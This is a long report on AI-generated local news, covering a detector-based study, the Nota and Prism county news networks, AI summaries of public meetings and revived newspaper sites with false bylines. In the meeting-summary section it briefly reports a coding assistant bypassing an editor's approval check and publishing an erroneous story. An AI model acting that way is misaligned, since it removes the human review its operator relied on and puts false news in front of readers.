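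The 5 percent error rate for human-written articles is far below the 61 percent that Scott Maier found by asking the people in local news stories. Someone checking from a desk can look up a Medicaid figure but usually cannot tell whether a reporter misunderstood an interview. Comparing the AI-generated and human-written articles is therefore more informative than either rate alone. If both rates held for the whole sample, about 4,000 AI-generated articles and 8,500 human-written ones would contain an error that a desk check could find.

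### The detector company's part in the study

Four of the preprint's seven authors worked for Pangram, according to the university's own account, Maryland Today's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*. They included Emi and the chief executive, Max Spero. The company sells its detector to publishers, who have more reason to buy it if they believe AI text is common. Requarth also objected that Spero had used Pangram's results to accuse individual journalists on social media. Jenna Russell, the lead author, replied to similar criticism from Taranto that the study reports overall trends and does not accuse anyone, although the preprint named well-known op-ed writers beside their labels.

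The conflict of interest is a good reason to set aside the company's 0.001 percent figure, but the main result doesn't depend on it. Jabarian and Imas, who declared no conflict, and Epoch AI both found few or no false positives. Requarth withdrew part of his criticism after speaking to independent computer scientists, and now accepts that Pangram is accurate on text written entirely by the major models.

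The researchers have released their data, so others can repeat the analysis with a different detector. They have added articles up to 12 June 2026 and re-scored the older ones with Pangram 3.3, according to *Updates*, the changelog that AI News Audit began in 2025, but they give no new overall percentage. Pangram had earlier found AI text in 6.96 percent of 857,434 articles from 1 July 2024, in a count published by the news data company NewsCatcher. That count covered a different set of sites, so comparing it with the audit's 9 percent does not show a rise.

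### Did AI text replace reporting?

The study cannot show whether the flagged articles replaced reporting or added to it, because the researchers did not count what each newspaper had covered before it began publishing AI text. They did look for signs of original reporting. Among flagged articles with a quotation of more than 50 words, 76.1 percent had at least one that Pangram classified as human-written. For example, an AI-generated article in the Saline River News about a university arts building included a genuine statement from Peggy Doss about a grant. But a reporter can copy such a statement from a press release without calling anyone, and a detector cannot verify that the person quoted said the words.

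The ten reporters' archives might show more about how they used AI. If they published more stories as they adopted it but still interviewed as many people per story, the software was probably saving them time for more reporting. If they published more stories with fewer interviews, it was probably helping them rewrite other people's material faster.

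## AI news sites for underserved counties: Nota News and Prism News

Two companies have tested whether AI can supply news to counties that have lost their newspapers. Nota, which sells AI tools to newsrooms, ran 11 county news sites from September 2025 through March 2026. Prism Media, a startup in Tel Aviv, announced a network of more than 200 sites in May 2026 and closed it in August. Prism said the network covered 84 counties, along with hobbies and large employers. Nota had two part-time editors, while Prism published its stories without anyone reading them first. Both companies rewrote local reporters' work and presented old events as news.

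Earlier networks had already shown that such sites are cheap to run. Hoodline, a group of American city news sites, published AI-assisted stories under the names of reporters who did not exist. Good Daily, a set of AI-generated newsletters, aggregated local news for 355 towns and cities. One person ran all of them, according to Local News Industry Pulse's *A look inside an AI generated local newsletter network*, and testimonials in dozens of places used the same avatars. Nota's plan was more ambitious, because its editors were supposed to work from public records instead of other outlets' articles.

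### What Nota planned

Nota's software was meant to do most of the searching and drafting. Axios' *AI-powered news sites launch in Henrico and Chesterfield* describes a dashboard that gathered material from public records, meetings, permits, press releases and news wires, then produced story suggestions ranked by predicted engagement. The tool could also draft the article. Josh Brandau, Nota's chief executive, told Axios that company policy allowed reporters to use only primary sources, such as public records and government documents, and that the editorial staff wrote and fact-checked every story.

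In its launch press release, which Poynter (2026) quotes, Nota promised daily coverage of government, schools, sports and community issues in English and Spanish. It said its own language model, Polaris, would produce the text and its editors would oversee it. On LinkedIn, Brandau called the sites "nearly automated" and predicted that one bilingual editor would soon be able to oversee ten or more communities.

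Nota had built Polaris from open-source models and trained it further on articles from customers who had agreed. Brandau said it therefore hallucinated less than general-purpose models. Even if he was right, fewer hallucinations would not have prevented most of the problems, because the facts in the stories were largely real and other people had gathered them.

### How the stories were made

Jorge Rodriguez, a science and environment journalist in Guatemala, worked on five of the sites. Isabella Rolz, Nota's editorial director, oversaw the other six. Rodriguez told Poynter that he would not normally take a job covering an American county. His goal was 10 to 15 stories a day, or two to three for each of his sites.

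He often found material by searching Google for the county and using what came up, including articles from local news outlets. He ran an article through Nota's AI tools, looked over the result and published it under his own name. He used Google Translate for the Spanish version.

Poynter found more than 70 stories, going back to October, that used other people's reporting, writing or photographs without credit. The material came from at least 53 journalists at 29 outlets. Most of the copies kept the original's structure and information and changed the wording a little. Poynter also found more than 30 copied images.

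These numbers are a minimum, and we cannot tell from them what share of Nota's output was copied. A single editor publishing ten stories a day, five days a week, would produce about 1,300 in six months. Seventy is a small part of that, but a rewritten story is hard to recognise unless someone has seen the original.

The copying also produced false news. On 3 March 2026, the site for Davis and Weber counties in Utah reported that the state legislature had passed a bill on unlicensed day care, but the bill had passed two years earlier. Nota's source was a story that the Salt Lake City television station KSL had published on 29 February 2024. Daniel Woodruff, the KSL reporter, had spent hours finding and interviewing sources, and his exclusive quotations appeared in Nota's version without attribution. He pointed out that the bill was already law, that the lawmaker in the story had left the legislature,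 and that the story's only connection to Weber County was that the county is in Utah.

Nota's tools usually removed the name of the original outlet, but one story about a fight at a high school kept the words "The Star is not naming the students involved". The article did not otherwise mention the Star, which was the *Kansas City Star*. Other stories had quotation marks around paraphrases, or around sentences that nobody had spoken.

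Even the stories based on press releases had odd mistakes. The painter Georgia O'Keeffe became "Ga. O'Keeffe", and a police dog became a "K-nine". Both look like misapplied newspaper style rules, which abbreviate state names and spell out numbers below ten. An editor with time to read the text would have caught both at once.

### Quotas and missing rules

Tom Lappas, publisher of the *Henrico Citizen* in Virginia, complained that Nota's Henrico site had stolen his paper's stories and photographs. Axios asked Nota about the complaint on Friday 27 March, and by the time it published its report the following Monday, Nota had started removing articles. Axios' *AI local news network shuts down after plagiarism found* reports that Nota fired Rodriguez that Monday afternoon and that all 11 sites were offline by Tuesday. Brandau told Poynter at the start of an interview that the shutdown was a pause,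 but half an hour later he said the sites would probably not return.

Brandau blamed a "failure of contractor journalists to follow our editorial standards". Rodriguez (2026) apologised to the reporters in a written statement and accepted that he should have applied his own standards. But he also described a workplace that had no clear editorial guidelines or editors and emphasised productivity over content. He told Poynter that Nota had no written rules and never told him to avoid local news stories. When he asked in an early meeting how to credit photographs, he was told, "Don't worry about that now".

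Dulce Ramos, a third journalist who worked on the sites until December, said she used only official websites and public images. To cover a county board, she listened to the meeting and took screenshots from the video. Nota's stated policy was therefore workable, and she followed it, but she produced 10 to 15 stories a week, the number Rodriguez was supposed to publish in a day.

Brandau is right that a language model did not choose to take the *Citizen*'s articles, but his explanation is incomplete. Rolz, who declined to comment, had her byline on 41 of the stories that Poynter identified, so this was not one freelancer's misconduct. Nota had set a target that its own sourcing policy made almost impossible to meet, and it employed nobody to check how the editors were meeting it. Every article also went through Nota's own software, which gave the company an unusually good opportunity to prevent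 the copying. A simple check could have held back any source text that carried another outlet's name or a reporter's byline.

Nota also defended the sites as "live experiments" that it had never meant the public to see. Brandau said each story had perhaps three, six or nine views, mostly from Nota's own engineers. The low readership is plausible, but the company had not kept the sites private. Its press release listed all 11 web addresses, and the Center for Cooperative Media at Montclair State University covered the launch the same day in *Restoring local news* (Amditis, 2025). The sites told people where to vote, and one had a page asking readers for $5 a month to support local journalism. Brandau said this page was also a test and raised no money.

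Officials in Henrico and neighbouring Chesterfield told Axios that they had not known the sites existed. Research on municipal borrowing suggests that local governments spend more carefully when they know a reporter is watching, but these sites cannot have had that effect.

The copying also damaged Nota's main business. Some of the copied articles belonged to Nota's own customers, including the television company Nexstar, which had a $600,000 deal with Nota, according to Nota's website. The *Boston Globe* had used Nota for headline suggestions and search terms. It had no part in the county sites, but its editors told staff in a memo to stop using the product and said they were ending the contract. Kennedy's *The Boston Globe ends its use of the AI tool Nota* reproduces the memo. On 16 April Brandau published an opinion piece titled "What we learned from a failed Nota News experiment", which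 is listed on Poynter's *Artificial Intelligence* page.

### Prism's invented reporters

People supervised Prism as a whole, but "individual articles are not hand-edited before publication", according to its AI disclosure, quoted in Interlochen Public Radio's *Michigan’s newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others’ reporting* (2026). Prism attributed its articles to about 40 invented reporters, including one with the title "Dr." who wrote about a measles outbreak. On its website, a small "AI" badge beside each name linked to an explanation. Its social media accounts, where many people come across local news, do not seem to have had this label.

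The site for Grand Traverse County, Michigan, published two to six local stories a day. If the other county sites published at the same rate, Prism was publishing 168 to 504 local stories a day. LinkedIn listed four employees. Spending five minutes reading each story would have taken them a combined 14 to 42 hours a day, not counting the hobby and workplace sites. Their supervision of the "publication as a whole" therefore could not have included reading most of it.

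Daniel Koren, a co-founder of Prism, denied that it copied articles. In Spin Class' *The Tiny Israeli Start-Up Behind Hundreds of AI Pink Slime News Sites* (2026), he said that the system used licensed AI search tools to gather facts from several independent sources and then wrote a completely new article. The distinction matters legally because copyright does not protect facts, but it matters less to the people who gathered them. Prism never contacted Jonah Ezell, a young chicken farmer in northern Michigan. Its article about him summarised a story by the local broadcaster UpNorthLive, and the AI illustration showed farm buildings he does not own.

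The best measure of how much Prism took from one source comes from Allan Leibowitz, who runs digitalDrummer, an Australian hobby site about electronic drums. He compared the two sites' output and found that Prism had published corresponding articles for eight of the ten stories digitalDrummer ran between 10 June and 15 July 2026, including interviews and the results of digitalDrummer's own product tests. He discovered this after Koren emailed him one of the Prism articles, which ranked drum modules using an outdated version of his test results, and suggested that he share it with his readers.

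Prism's local stories had similar faults. One placed Traverse City in southwest Michigan, when it is in the northwest of the state's Lower Peninsula. Another gave the wrong reason for a petition to recall the county prosecutor. An illustration of a flood showed sheriff's deputies rescuing people in a life raft, which had not happened.

The most harmful error was in Prism's version of an Interlochen Public Radio story about a teenager who had been attacked in a residential facility. According to Spin Class, the station had interviewed a parent and withheld the teenager's name, but Prism published it. Maxwell Howard, the station's reporter, guessed that the software had identified the teenager from other public sources, such as government records. If he was right, Prism exposed the teenager by combining several sources, the practice Koren offered as proof that it did not copy.

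Prism removed the name and corrected other stories after the station wrote to it. Koren argued that an automated system has an advantage because each fix "can immediately become a permanent improvement". This is true of templates. It is also true of fixed rules around a language model, such as a ban on naming minors in reports of abuse, provided the software can recognise the people and stories the rule covers. It is not necessarily true of other errors, because a model corrected on the location of Traverse City may still misplace another town. In practice, Prism relied for corrections on the newsrooms whose work it rewrote.

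### The flood death and the robbery in Gallup

In late July 2026, monsoon rains flooded streets and damaged homes in Gallup, a small city in McKinley County, New Mexico, while the city was also dealing with a large water main break. That week, Prism McKinley County published a story about a woman who had drowned in floods the year before. Matt Robinson, the city's tourism and marketing manager, said the story led people to believe that the current flooding had killed her. City officials said the flooding had caused no deaths or injuries (Lohmann, 2026, *As Gallup officials respond to recent flooding*).

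On 18 July, Prism News reported that two women had been robbed and beaten at the local Walmart, one of the town's main grocery stores. The robbery took place on 3 March 2020. The article gave this date further down, so its facts may have been strictly correct, but people on Facebook shared it about 250 times and left dozens of comments, most of them complaining about security at the store. Erin Toadlena-Pablo, the police chief, did not know where Prism had found the information.

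The police department responded with a Facebook post advising residents to rely on verified sources or official government channels. City officials had decided to warn the public during a meeting about the floods and the broken water main. The advice was reasonable during an emergency, but following it permanently would leave residents dependent on the institutions that local reporters are supposed to check.

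Koren told Spin Class that most Prism sites had very little traffic, and many had virtually no readers because Google had not yet indexed them. But the site covering Gallup, Prism McKinley County, found an audience on Facebook. It had about 7,400 followers there, the most of any Prism site in New Mexico. That is roughly a tenth of the county's population, although some followers may live elsewhere. A news site with hardly any direct visitors can still spread a false report if one post circulates on social media.

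After Lohmann's article appeared, Prism published a story headlined "Gallup officials warn AI news is spreading flood misinformation". Straight Arrow News' *When AI reports the news* notes that the story cited Lohmann's reporting but never identified Prism as the outlet the officials had complained about. Prism's software had apparently rewritten the warning as it would any other local story.

### Why thin coverage produces old news

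Zachary Metzger, who directs Medill's count of local news outlets, considered the old stories a predictable result of using AI where there is little reporting. He told Straight Arrow News that a system with few recent articles to draw on will use articles from a year or several years earlier, and cannot detect that they are old.

As a simplified example, suppose the software has to publish four stories a day about a county, or 28 a week. If the local outlets together produce 100 articles a week, it can choose from those of the past few days. If they produce only 10, it is 18 stories short every week and has to fill the gap with older articles or material from social media. If it uses only older articles, after ten weeks it will have used 180, which is everything those outlets published in the 18 weeks before the site started, and each further week will use up almost two more weeks of old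 articles.

The old material is easy to mistake for new. Newspaper stories often give the day of the week without the year, and if someone reposts an account of a 2020 robbery on Facebook, the post might be dated July 2026. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, who had been following Prism's growth, told Lohmann that the McKinley County site seemed to rely largely on Facebook posts, whereas Prism's sites elsewhere mostly used news reports or other credible sources. A search tool that looks for close matches adds to the problem, because during a flood in which nobody has died, last year's drowning may be the best match for a search about flood deaths in Gallup.

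Scarcity is not the only cause. ARLnow, a local news site in Arlington, Virginia, used GPT-4 to write a newsletter of story summaries, and the model presented old stories as current, according to the newsletter News Machines. In Utah, Rodriguez could have found newer reporting than a two-year-old television story. The Walmart article included the date of the robbery, so Prism's software had the information needed to recognise the story as old.

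Prism could have prevented that error with a rule much like the one that would have stopped the Los Angeles Times from reporting a 1925 earthquake. The software could compare the date of the event with today's date and hold the story if the gap is more than a week or if it finds no date. But the rule would leave a thinly covered county with very few stories, perhaps 10 a week instead of 28 in the example above. A company that wants to publish every day to earn advertising money has a reason not to adopt it.

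### Were the counties news deserts?

Both companies used Medill's research to explain why their sites were needed. Nota said it had chosen its first counties with Medill's data, and Brandau wrote that it was starting in places that "no longer have local outlets". But Axios's local reporters found that several of the sites were in counties Medill did not list as news deserts. Johnson County, Kansas, in the suburbs of Kansas City, already had dedicated local outlets. Henrico had the *Citizen*, whose publisher had covered the county for 28 years.

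Prism began a press release with the claim that "Most of America does not have a local news outlet". By Medill's latest count, fewer than 8 percent of counties have none. The release gave Onondaga County, New York, as an example of a place Prism served. Onondaga includes Syracuse, which has a newspaper and several television stations. Grand Traverse County had at least the public radio station and the broadcaster whose stories Prism was rewriting.

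McKinley County is closer to the kind of place the companies described, but it was not a news desert either. Its daily newspaper, the *Gallup Independent*, closed in February 2026 after more than a century. The weekly *Gallup Sun*, a monthly magazine and two public radio stations in nearby communities remained, so Metzger would not count it as one. He noticed that several of Prism's 84 counties had lost a newspaper fairly recently and suspected that this had encouraged the company to move in. But Lohmann dates the start of Prism's Gallup site to October 2025, four months before the *Independent* closed, so the site at first competed with a daily paper.

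Mahadevan, by contrast, assumed from Prism's poor sources that the county was a news desert. A weekly paper is enough to keep a county off Medill's list, but it cannot supply fresh material for several stories a day. The *Sun* did report the important local news. In the spring it broke the story of a proposed data centre at the Gallup Tradeport, including the council's vote to defer it. Prism's later version gave the wrong day for the vote.

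So neither company tested its product in a place shown to have no local reporting. The results in such a county would probably have been worse. Prism's method needs recent articles to rewrite, and Rodriguez could meet his quota only because other outlets had covered the same counties. Ramos's method would still have worked, as long as the local government posted its meetings online.

Prism closed in August without explaining why. Howard (2026) reported in *Prism News shuts down network* that its website was left with a notice saying the company had "completed our initial experiment". Prism had also cleared its articles from Facebook pages across the country, so anyone in Gallup who had believed the story about the drowning could no longer return to it to find a correction.

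### What a ten-dollar story leaves out

Brandau told the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2026 that a Nota News story cost less than $10 to produce. Rodriguez was earning $30 an hour by the end, so even with free software, $10 would have paid for only 20 minutes of his time to find a subject, generate the article, check it and translate it. Lappas objected that nobody could watch a three-hour meeting and verify an AI summary at that price. At Rodriguez's rate, watching the recording once would cost $90.

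He said a properly reported and fact-checked article costs hundreds or thousands of dollars, including the reporter's and editor's time and charges for public records. By those figures, reporting costs at least ten times as much as Nota's product, and possibly hundreds of times.

Ramos's work suggests what Nota's stories would have cost if everyone had followed the policy. If she worked 20 hours a week at $30 an hour, then at 10 to 15 stories a week, each would have cost $40 to $60. Her actual hours and pay may have been different, but even at twice that price, a story based on a meeting or an official document would be cheap by newspaper standards.

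Microsoft was a partner in Nota's launch but, by Brandau's account, put no money into the sites. Dudley (2026), in *Microsoft backs Washington’s expanding news fellowship*, reports that it is now giving $500,000 over two years, or $250,000 a year, for reporting positions in Grant, Douglas and Chelan, rural counties in Washington state where it has data centres. The table shows how many stories the money would buy at different prices if all of it went on producing them.

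| Cost per story | Stories per year | Stories per county per week |
|---|---|---|
| $10 (Nota's upper figure) | 25,000 | 160 |
| $50 (estimate for Ramos's method) | 5,000 | 32 |
| $300 | 833 | 5 |
| $1,000 | 250 | 1.6 |
| $3,000 | 83 | 0.5 |

The first row has little practical use, because a rural county does not produce 160 meetings, permits and press releases worth writing about each week. To publish that much, a site would have to use trivial, old or copied material. Five reported stories a week would be modest for a newspaper, but many counties now get less. Reporters whose jobs depend on Microsoft may also find its data centres awkward to cover, a conflict that the cost per story does not reflect.

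Nota's price was also low because other organisations had paid for the reporting. For example, Nota's site copied nearly all of a story that Lappas's *Citizen* ran in January 2026 about a Henrico bakery and its Rosca de Reyes, a Mexican cake for Epiphany. Dina Weinstein, who wrote the story, had noticed videos of the cakes on social media. She visited the shop, interviewed the staff in Spanish, took photographs and looked up figures on the county's Hispanic population. Nota's dashboard could not have suggested the story, because none of this was in a public record or a press release.

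## AI summaries of public meetings: Civic Sunlight and Citizen Portal

Nota promised to write its county news from public records. Two other American companies base their services on one kind of public record, recordings of public meetings. Civic Sunlight, a startup in Maine, began emailing residents AI summaries of local meetings in 2024. Citizen Portal has collected meeting transcripts since 2023, and in October 2026 its founder launched Daily News, a network of local sites that draws on them. When no reporter attended a meeting, a summary gives residents new information without copying anyone's story. This makes meetings the best case for machine-written local news, although errors in these summaries are also likely to go unnoticed.

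### Meetings that no reporter attends

The number of journalists working in Maine fell from 2,600 to just over 700 in 25 years, according to state figures in Columbia Journalism Review's *The Rise of AI Local News* (2025). Tom Cochran, one of Civic Sunlight's two founders, recalled in Concord Monitor's *You can get a local news-ish product built entirely by A.I* (2024) that he asked officials in the town of Belfast whether reporters covered their council. They told him four had 25 years earlier and none did now.

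Even a well-staffed newsroom could not watch every public meeting. For *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, Martin and Venugopal (2026) collected recordings of more than 25,000 council meetings held in 115 California cities from 2015 to 2024. The meetings averaged three hours, which comes to about 65 hours per city per year. Watching 30 councils would fill a reporter's 2,000-hour working year, leaving no time to write about them or to watch school boards and planning commissions. The sample has no towns with fewer than 30,000 people, where meetings may well be shorter.

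At a Minnesota school board meeting that no reporter attended, the Anoka-Hennepin district considered whether to stop paying for employees' use of Ozempic and similar drugs, because premiums were about to rise by hundreds of dollars a month. An editor at MPR News, the state's public radio newsroom, spotted the subject in a report from LocalLens, an AI tool that monitors 250 local governments for the station. A reporter then found a second district with the same problem and wrote a story about the trend. This account comes from Pierce's *Building audience trust*, a sponsored article for the company that owns LocalLens, so it is advertising, but the example is specific and plausible.

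### How a recording becomes an article

Speech-recognition software first turns the recording into text, often getting names and technical terms wrong. Civic Sunlight's newsletter once called Megunticook Lake "Megunticock Lake". According to Citizen Portal's *Audit* (2026), the transcript of a council meeting in Mills, Wyoming, had "lane" in an ordinance about a lien, a legal claim on property, and gave a council president "an excused accent" instead of an excused absence. A budget board transcript in Red Tape Recordings' *Kennebunkport Budget Board* (2026) contains the phrase "mask gathering ordinance", which was almost certainly about mass gatherings. The site warns that its transcripts can also include plausible sentences that nobody spoke.

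Another program separates the voices, and a language model works out who each speaker is from clues in the text, such as a clerk calling someone to the microphone. Martin and Venugopal had research assistants identify 1,300 speakers and compared the results with their model's. Where both gave a name, the surnames matched exactly in 74 percent of cases. Most mismatches involved a real name attached to the wrong stretch of speech, not an invented name. The assistants also worked from transcripts, so some of the mistakes may be theirs. Even so, publishing a quotation under someone's name without listening to the recording would be risky.

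The model then has to select what matters from the meeting, and the California meetings covered about twelve issues each. The length of a discussion is a poor guide to its importance, since a council can approve a large contract in ten seconds and then argue about parking for an hour. Readers cannot tell from a summary that an item is missing.

The most serious errors arise when the AI writes the summary. In November 2024, Civic Sunlight told its readers in Concord, New Hampshire, that the city council had approved funding for Memorial Field and the Penacook Library Activity Center. The council had only discussed the field, and the city had funded the library years earlier. Catherine McLaughlin of the Concord Monitor blamed the model's lack of context. Her newspaper could point out the mistake because she had covered the meeting, but Belfast would have had no reporter to do so.

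More precise instructions can reduce this risk. In the California study, the model had to record for every issue whether the council had voted, what the tally was, and whether the vote settled the matter or only moved it to the next stage. For seven meetings, its answers on the first two points closely matched human labels.

A person can also check the draft. Nicholas De Leon, who runs the Tucson Daily Brief in Arizona in his spare time, compares each AI-drafted meeting report with the transcript before approving it, according to The Sam Ellis Show's *The Newsroom They're Trying to Build* (2026). This should catch an invented decision but may miss a name that is already wrong in the transcript, and De Leon says the software can mangle Spanish-language names. Once, a coding assistant bypassed his check and published a feature on proposed school closures without his specific approval. The story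 included a school that the district had already taken off the closure list. He replaced the story without a note about the earlier version, so readers who had seen it might never learn that it was wrong.

Citizen Portal uses software to check its drafts, and it has published the results as if they were news. The Mills transcript errors are public only because the company posted its audit notes as an article. *Content eligibility flag* (2025), Citizen Portal's page for Winter Harbor, Maine, is one line explaining why the software treated a meeting as suitable material. Anyone who had read these pages before publication would have held them back, though they do little harm and each has a notice that AI wrote it and makes mistakes.

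An older tool avoided most of these problems by starting from written agendas. The Lost Coast Outpost, an online newsroom in Humboldt County, California, used OpenAI's technology to build LoCOBot, which downloaded and summarised the agendas of local public meetings. The Outpost labelled the summaries as the program's work. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Can AI programs be trusted to report the news?*, the Outpost's editor, Hank Sims, reported no problems with accuracy. An agenda needs no transcription and contains no decisions to misreport, and it reaches residents in time for them to attend. LoCOBot was less reliable when it rewrote agendas for fun. In a bedtime story about the town of Arcata, it described the finance director as "hardworking and dedicated", though it had no information about her work.

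### Civic Sunlight in Maine

Cochran and his co-founder, David Mortlock, started in the coastal town of Camden. Civic Sunlight runs meeting transcripts through eight language models and its own code, then emails subscribers a short summary of each main topic with a link to the part of the video where it was discussed. The links are a useful safeguard because a reader who doubts a claim can check it in a minute or two.

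By the end of 2024, the free newsletter covered 24 towns and cities in Maine, Concord and Nashua in New Hampshire, and a few places in five other states. In May 2025, Columbia Journalism Review reported about twenty towns and more than a thousand subscribers. That is roughly 50 readers per town, a small number that may still be higher than the number who watch the recordings. Cochran put the cost at about $25 per meeting, less than a third of the $90 that Nota would have paid someone to watch a three-hour meeting. At that rate, covering a council that meets 22 times a year would cost about $550.

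After the early mistakes, the founders began working with the Midcoast Villager, a newspaper formed from four older Maine outlets. Its reporters can search summaries from every town in the database, including some without a public newsletter, such as the island of North Haven. Alex Seitz-Wald, the deputy manager, said the paper had never had the staff to cover all those towns, but its reporters could now read a summary and investigate further. Hearst's newspapers use their own tool, Assembly, in the same way, and their reporters make calls and verify facts, according to GXpress' *How an AI tool is enabling deeper local news coverage*.

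This arrangement protects only readers of the newspaper. The free newsletters were still written entirely by AI, and no reporter checks the meetings that the Villager decides not to pursue.

Cochran said the summaries were typically 90 to 95 percent accurate, but he did not say how he measured this or whether he was counting claims or whole summaries. If he meant claims, and a newsletter makes ten independent ones, between 40 and 65 percent of newsletters would contain at least one error (1 − 0.95¹⁰ and 1 − 0.9¹⁰). He acknowledged that even a 5 percent error rate is a problem in something the public reads.

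### Two tests of meeting summaries

Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, ran a more careful test with colleagues and described it in Columbia Journalism Review's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025). They gave four chatbots the transcripts and minutes of local government meetings in Cleveland, Long Beach (New York) and Clayton County (Georgia). Each chatbot received three prompts for a summary of about 200 words and three for about 500 words. The team ran each prompt five times because the same prompt can produce different answers, which gave them 120 summaries per meeting. They compared these with summaries written by people.

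Short summaries from three of the four chatbots were better than the human versions, with more facts and almost no fabrications. The chatbots' long summaries included only about half of the facts in the human ones and had more fabrications. ChatGPT-4o did best overall, with less than 1 percent of its facts invented or wrong. A person took three to four hours to write each long summary, while the software took about a minute. The team recommended publishing short summaries after a human fact-check and advised against publishing long ones.

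*Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (Zhong, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested newer models on 34 city council meetings. The researchers work for Cisco, which sells meeting software. For each meeting, two language models independently listed the main points and decisions, and software merged the two lists into a reference list of about 30 items. Two models then checked how many of a summary's claims agreed with the reference list and how many of its items the summary covered.

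| Model writing the summary | Claims judged accurate | Reference items covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70.3% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 89.6% |

The strongest model left out about three items per meeting, and the weakest about seven. The judges checked claims against the reference, not the transcript, so a true detail missing from the reference could count as an error. The accuracy column therefore does not mean that 30 percent of the claims were false. The two judges' accuracy scores for the same summary also differed by 11 to 14 percentage points on average across the whole benchmark, which included other kinds of meeting.

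Schellmann's result is therefore the better guide to how often a summary is false, though it covers only three local governments. The Cisco benchmark is more useful for measuring omissions. Both tests began with text, so neither covers mistakes in the transcript. Civic Sunlight could use a model as accurate as the best in these tests and still publish the wrong name for a lake because the transcript had it wrong.

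### Daily News and its local editors

Paul Allen, who co-founded the genealogy company Ancestry.com, started both Citizen Portal and Daily News. Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating Local News* quotes him as saying he wanted to "replace the loss of the newspapers". Anyone can apply to edit a Daily News site for their town, even without journalism experience. The software writes articles from Citizen Portal's data, makes social media clips and solicits advertising from local businesses. Editors can choose how many of the editorial decisions to make themselves.

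In early December 2026 the network had 45 publications. Thirty-four had a human editor, and employees of Allen's companies ran some of the sites. The other 11 were labeled as having "no local editor yet". Allen said 210 people had applied to be editors and that he expected to cover thousands of communities within months.

A site can have an editor and still get little supervision. Omar Billawala, a part-time contracts attorney in San Jose, spends four to six hours a day on three Daily News papers, for San Jose, San Francisco and Oakland, which averages at most two hours per paper. Articles credit a desk, such as business or profiles, instead of a person, and only some sites give any part of an editor's name. A reader who finds a mistake may not know who is responsible.

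Daily News uses AI to score each article's newsworthiness, sources and political leaning after publication. None of these criteria directly tests whether the article matches the recording, and scoring after publication cannot stop an error from reaching readers.

Editors pay at least $299 a month. Once subscriptions have covered the fee, Daily News takes half of further revenue. If a subscription cost $5 a month, an editor would need 60 subscribers to break even, which would be hard in the towns of a few hundred people that Allen says are signing up. South Shore News, which publishes AI stories about government meetings in 19 communities south of Boston, had 350 paid subscribers in June 2026, or about 18 per community. It had just begun charging, so the number may grow. Its founder and editor, Justin Evans, also sits on the select board, the governing body, of one of the towns it covers.

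### What a meeting summary leaves out

Most of these meetings would otherwise get no story, so supporters do not have to show that a summary is as good as a reporter's work. Cochran said that the technology would not save local news and that he wanted to make people "slightly more informed". Tim Regan-Porter, who runs the Colorado Press Association, told Hutchins (*AI ‘newsroom’ coming to your town in Colorado?*, 2026) that a clearly labelled digest could be useful where there is very little coverage. But he worries that residents will think their community has enough news and become less willing to pay for reporting. This is plausible, but nobody in the dispute has offered evidence for it.

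The objection is stronger where a newspaper already exists. Daily News has been looking for editors in Aurora, which has the weekly *Aurora Sentinel*, and in Ouray, which has the *Ouray County Plaindealer*. Allen has said he would not compete with a local paper that paid for his tools. Erin McIntyre, the *Plaindealer*'s co-owner, rejected the idea of a partnership because she considers the technology unreliable. In the *Midcoast Villager* pages of his blog, Kennedy called South Shore News "appalling" and argued that such coverage undermines people trying to do the work properly.

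Even an accurate summary lacks background. City Bureau, a nonprofit newsroom in Chicago, runs a network called Documenters that trains and pays residents in more than 20 cities to attend meetings and take notes. One Documenter said that people who arrive after several earlier discussions "don't know exactly what they're talking about". City Bureau's *Many Organizations Are Using AI Coverage* (2026) describes an AI tool that uses earlier notes to draft a briefing for Documenters on the agency's history, regular speakers and jargon. Editors who know the subject then correct the draft. The same material could help a summariser avoid errors like the one in Concord, but it exists only because people went to the earlier meetings.

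Summarising software also doesn't follow up on gaps in the record. In January 2026 the council in Wenatchee, Washington, discussed a contract with a homeless shelter, the Rescue Mission, and the transcript had two figures for the monthly cost, $11,562.98 and $1,562.88. According to Citizen Portal's *Internal audit of draft articles (issues identified and resolved)* (2026), the software reported both instead of guessing, and noted that nobody from the shelter had spoken in response to allegations against it. This was careful, but it left residents with a $10,000 discrepancy and unanswered allegations. A reporter could have settled the cost with a call to city hall and asked the shelter about the allegations.

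The record is also limited to what people chose to say in public. Martin and Venugopal found that most council votes in California were unanimous. Many of these votes were probably on routine business, but members may also have settled disagreements before the meeting. The residents who spoke were older, whiter, and more likely to be male and to own their homes than registered voters in general. An accurate summary of a meeting where residents opposed new housing can therefore misrepresent opinion in the town as a whole.

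De Leon went beyond that record in his reporting on a rumoured Costco by asking the town of Oro Valley, the developer and the company whether a store was coming. The town confirmed that it was in talks, the developer was open to a large store, and Costco declined to comment. De Leon asked the questions himself and used AI to help with the writing.

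## Old newspaper names on AI-written sites

Some operators have taken over the name and web address of a newspaper people already knew, whereas Nota and Prism had to find readers for unknown sites. They have filled these sites with text that is, or appears to be, machine-written. Some of the sites credit real journalists who had nothing to do with the stories. These false bylines are harder to spot than Prism's invented reporters, because a reader who looks up the name will find a real journalist's career.

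### The Ashland Daily Tidings

The *Ashland Daily Tidings* began publishing in southern Oregon in 1876. Its last owner, Rosebud Media, shut down in January 2023, and the paper's web address lapsed. A new Tidings site with eight contributors appeared at the same address almost immediately. An Oregon Public Broadcasting (OPB) investigation, *AI slop is already invading Oregon’s local journalism* (Haas, 2024), found that none of them was a reporter working in southern Oregon.

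One of the eight was Joe Minihane, a British journalist and author. Ten stories appeared under his name in his supposed first month. Reporting them would have required more than 1,200 miles of travel, including a ski trip, and meals at 15 restaurants in Roseburg. Minihane had been to Oregon once, on holiday in Portland, and learned about the articles from OPB. Two other contributors were correspondents for the *Daily Mail* in London, and two had once worked as journalists in southern Oregon. After OPB began contacting these people, more than half of the names disappeared from the contributors' page, and different bylines replaced them on stories already published.

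The reporting in the articles was often real, but it came from other outlets. Bert Etling, a former editor of the Tidings, now runs Ashland.news, a nonprofit site covering the same town. He noticed the revived Tidings because its stories repeated his reporters' facts and quotations under new headlines, with slightly altered sentences. OPB's journalists found their stories there too.

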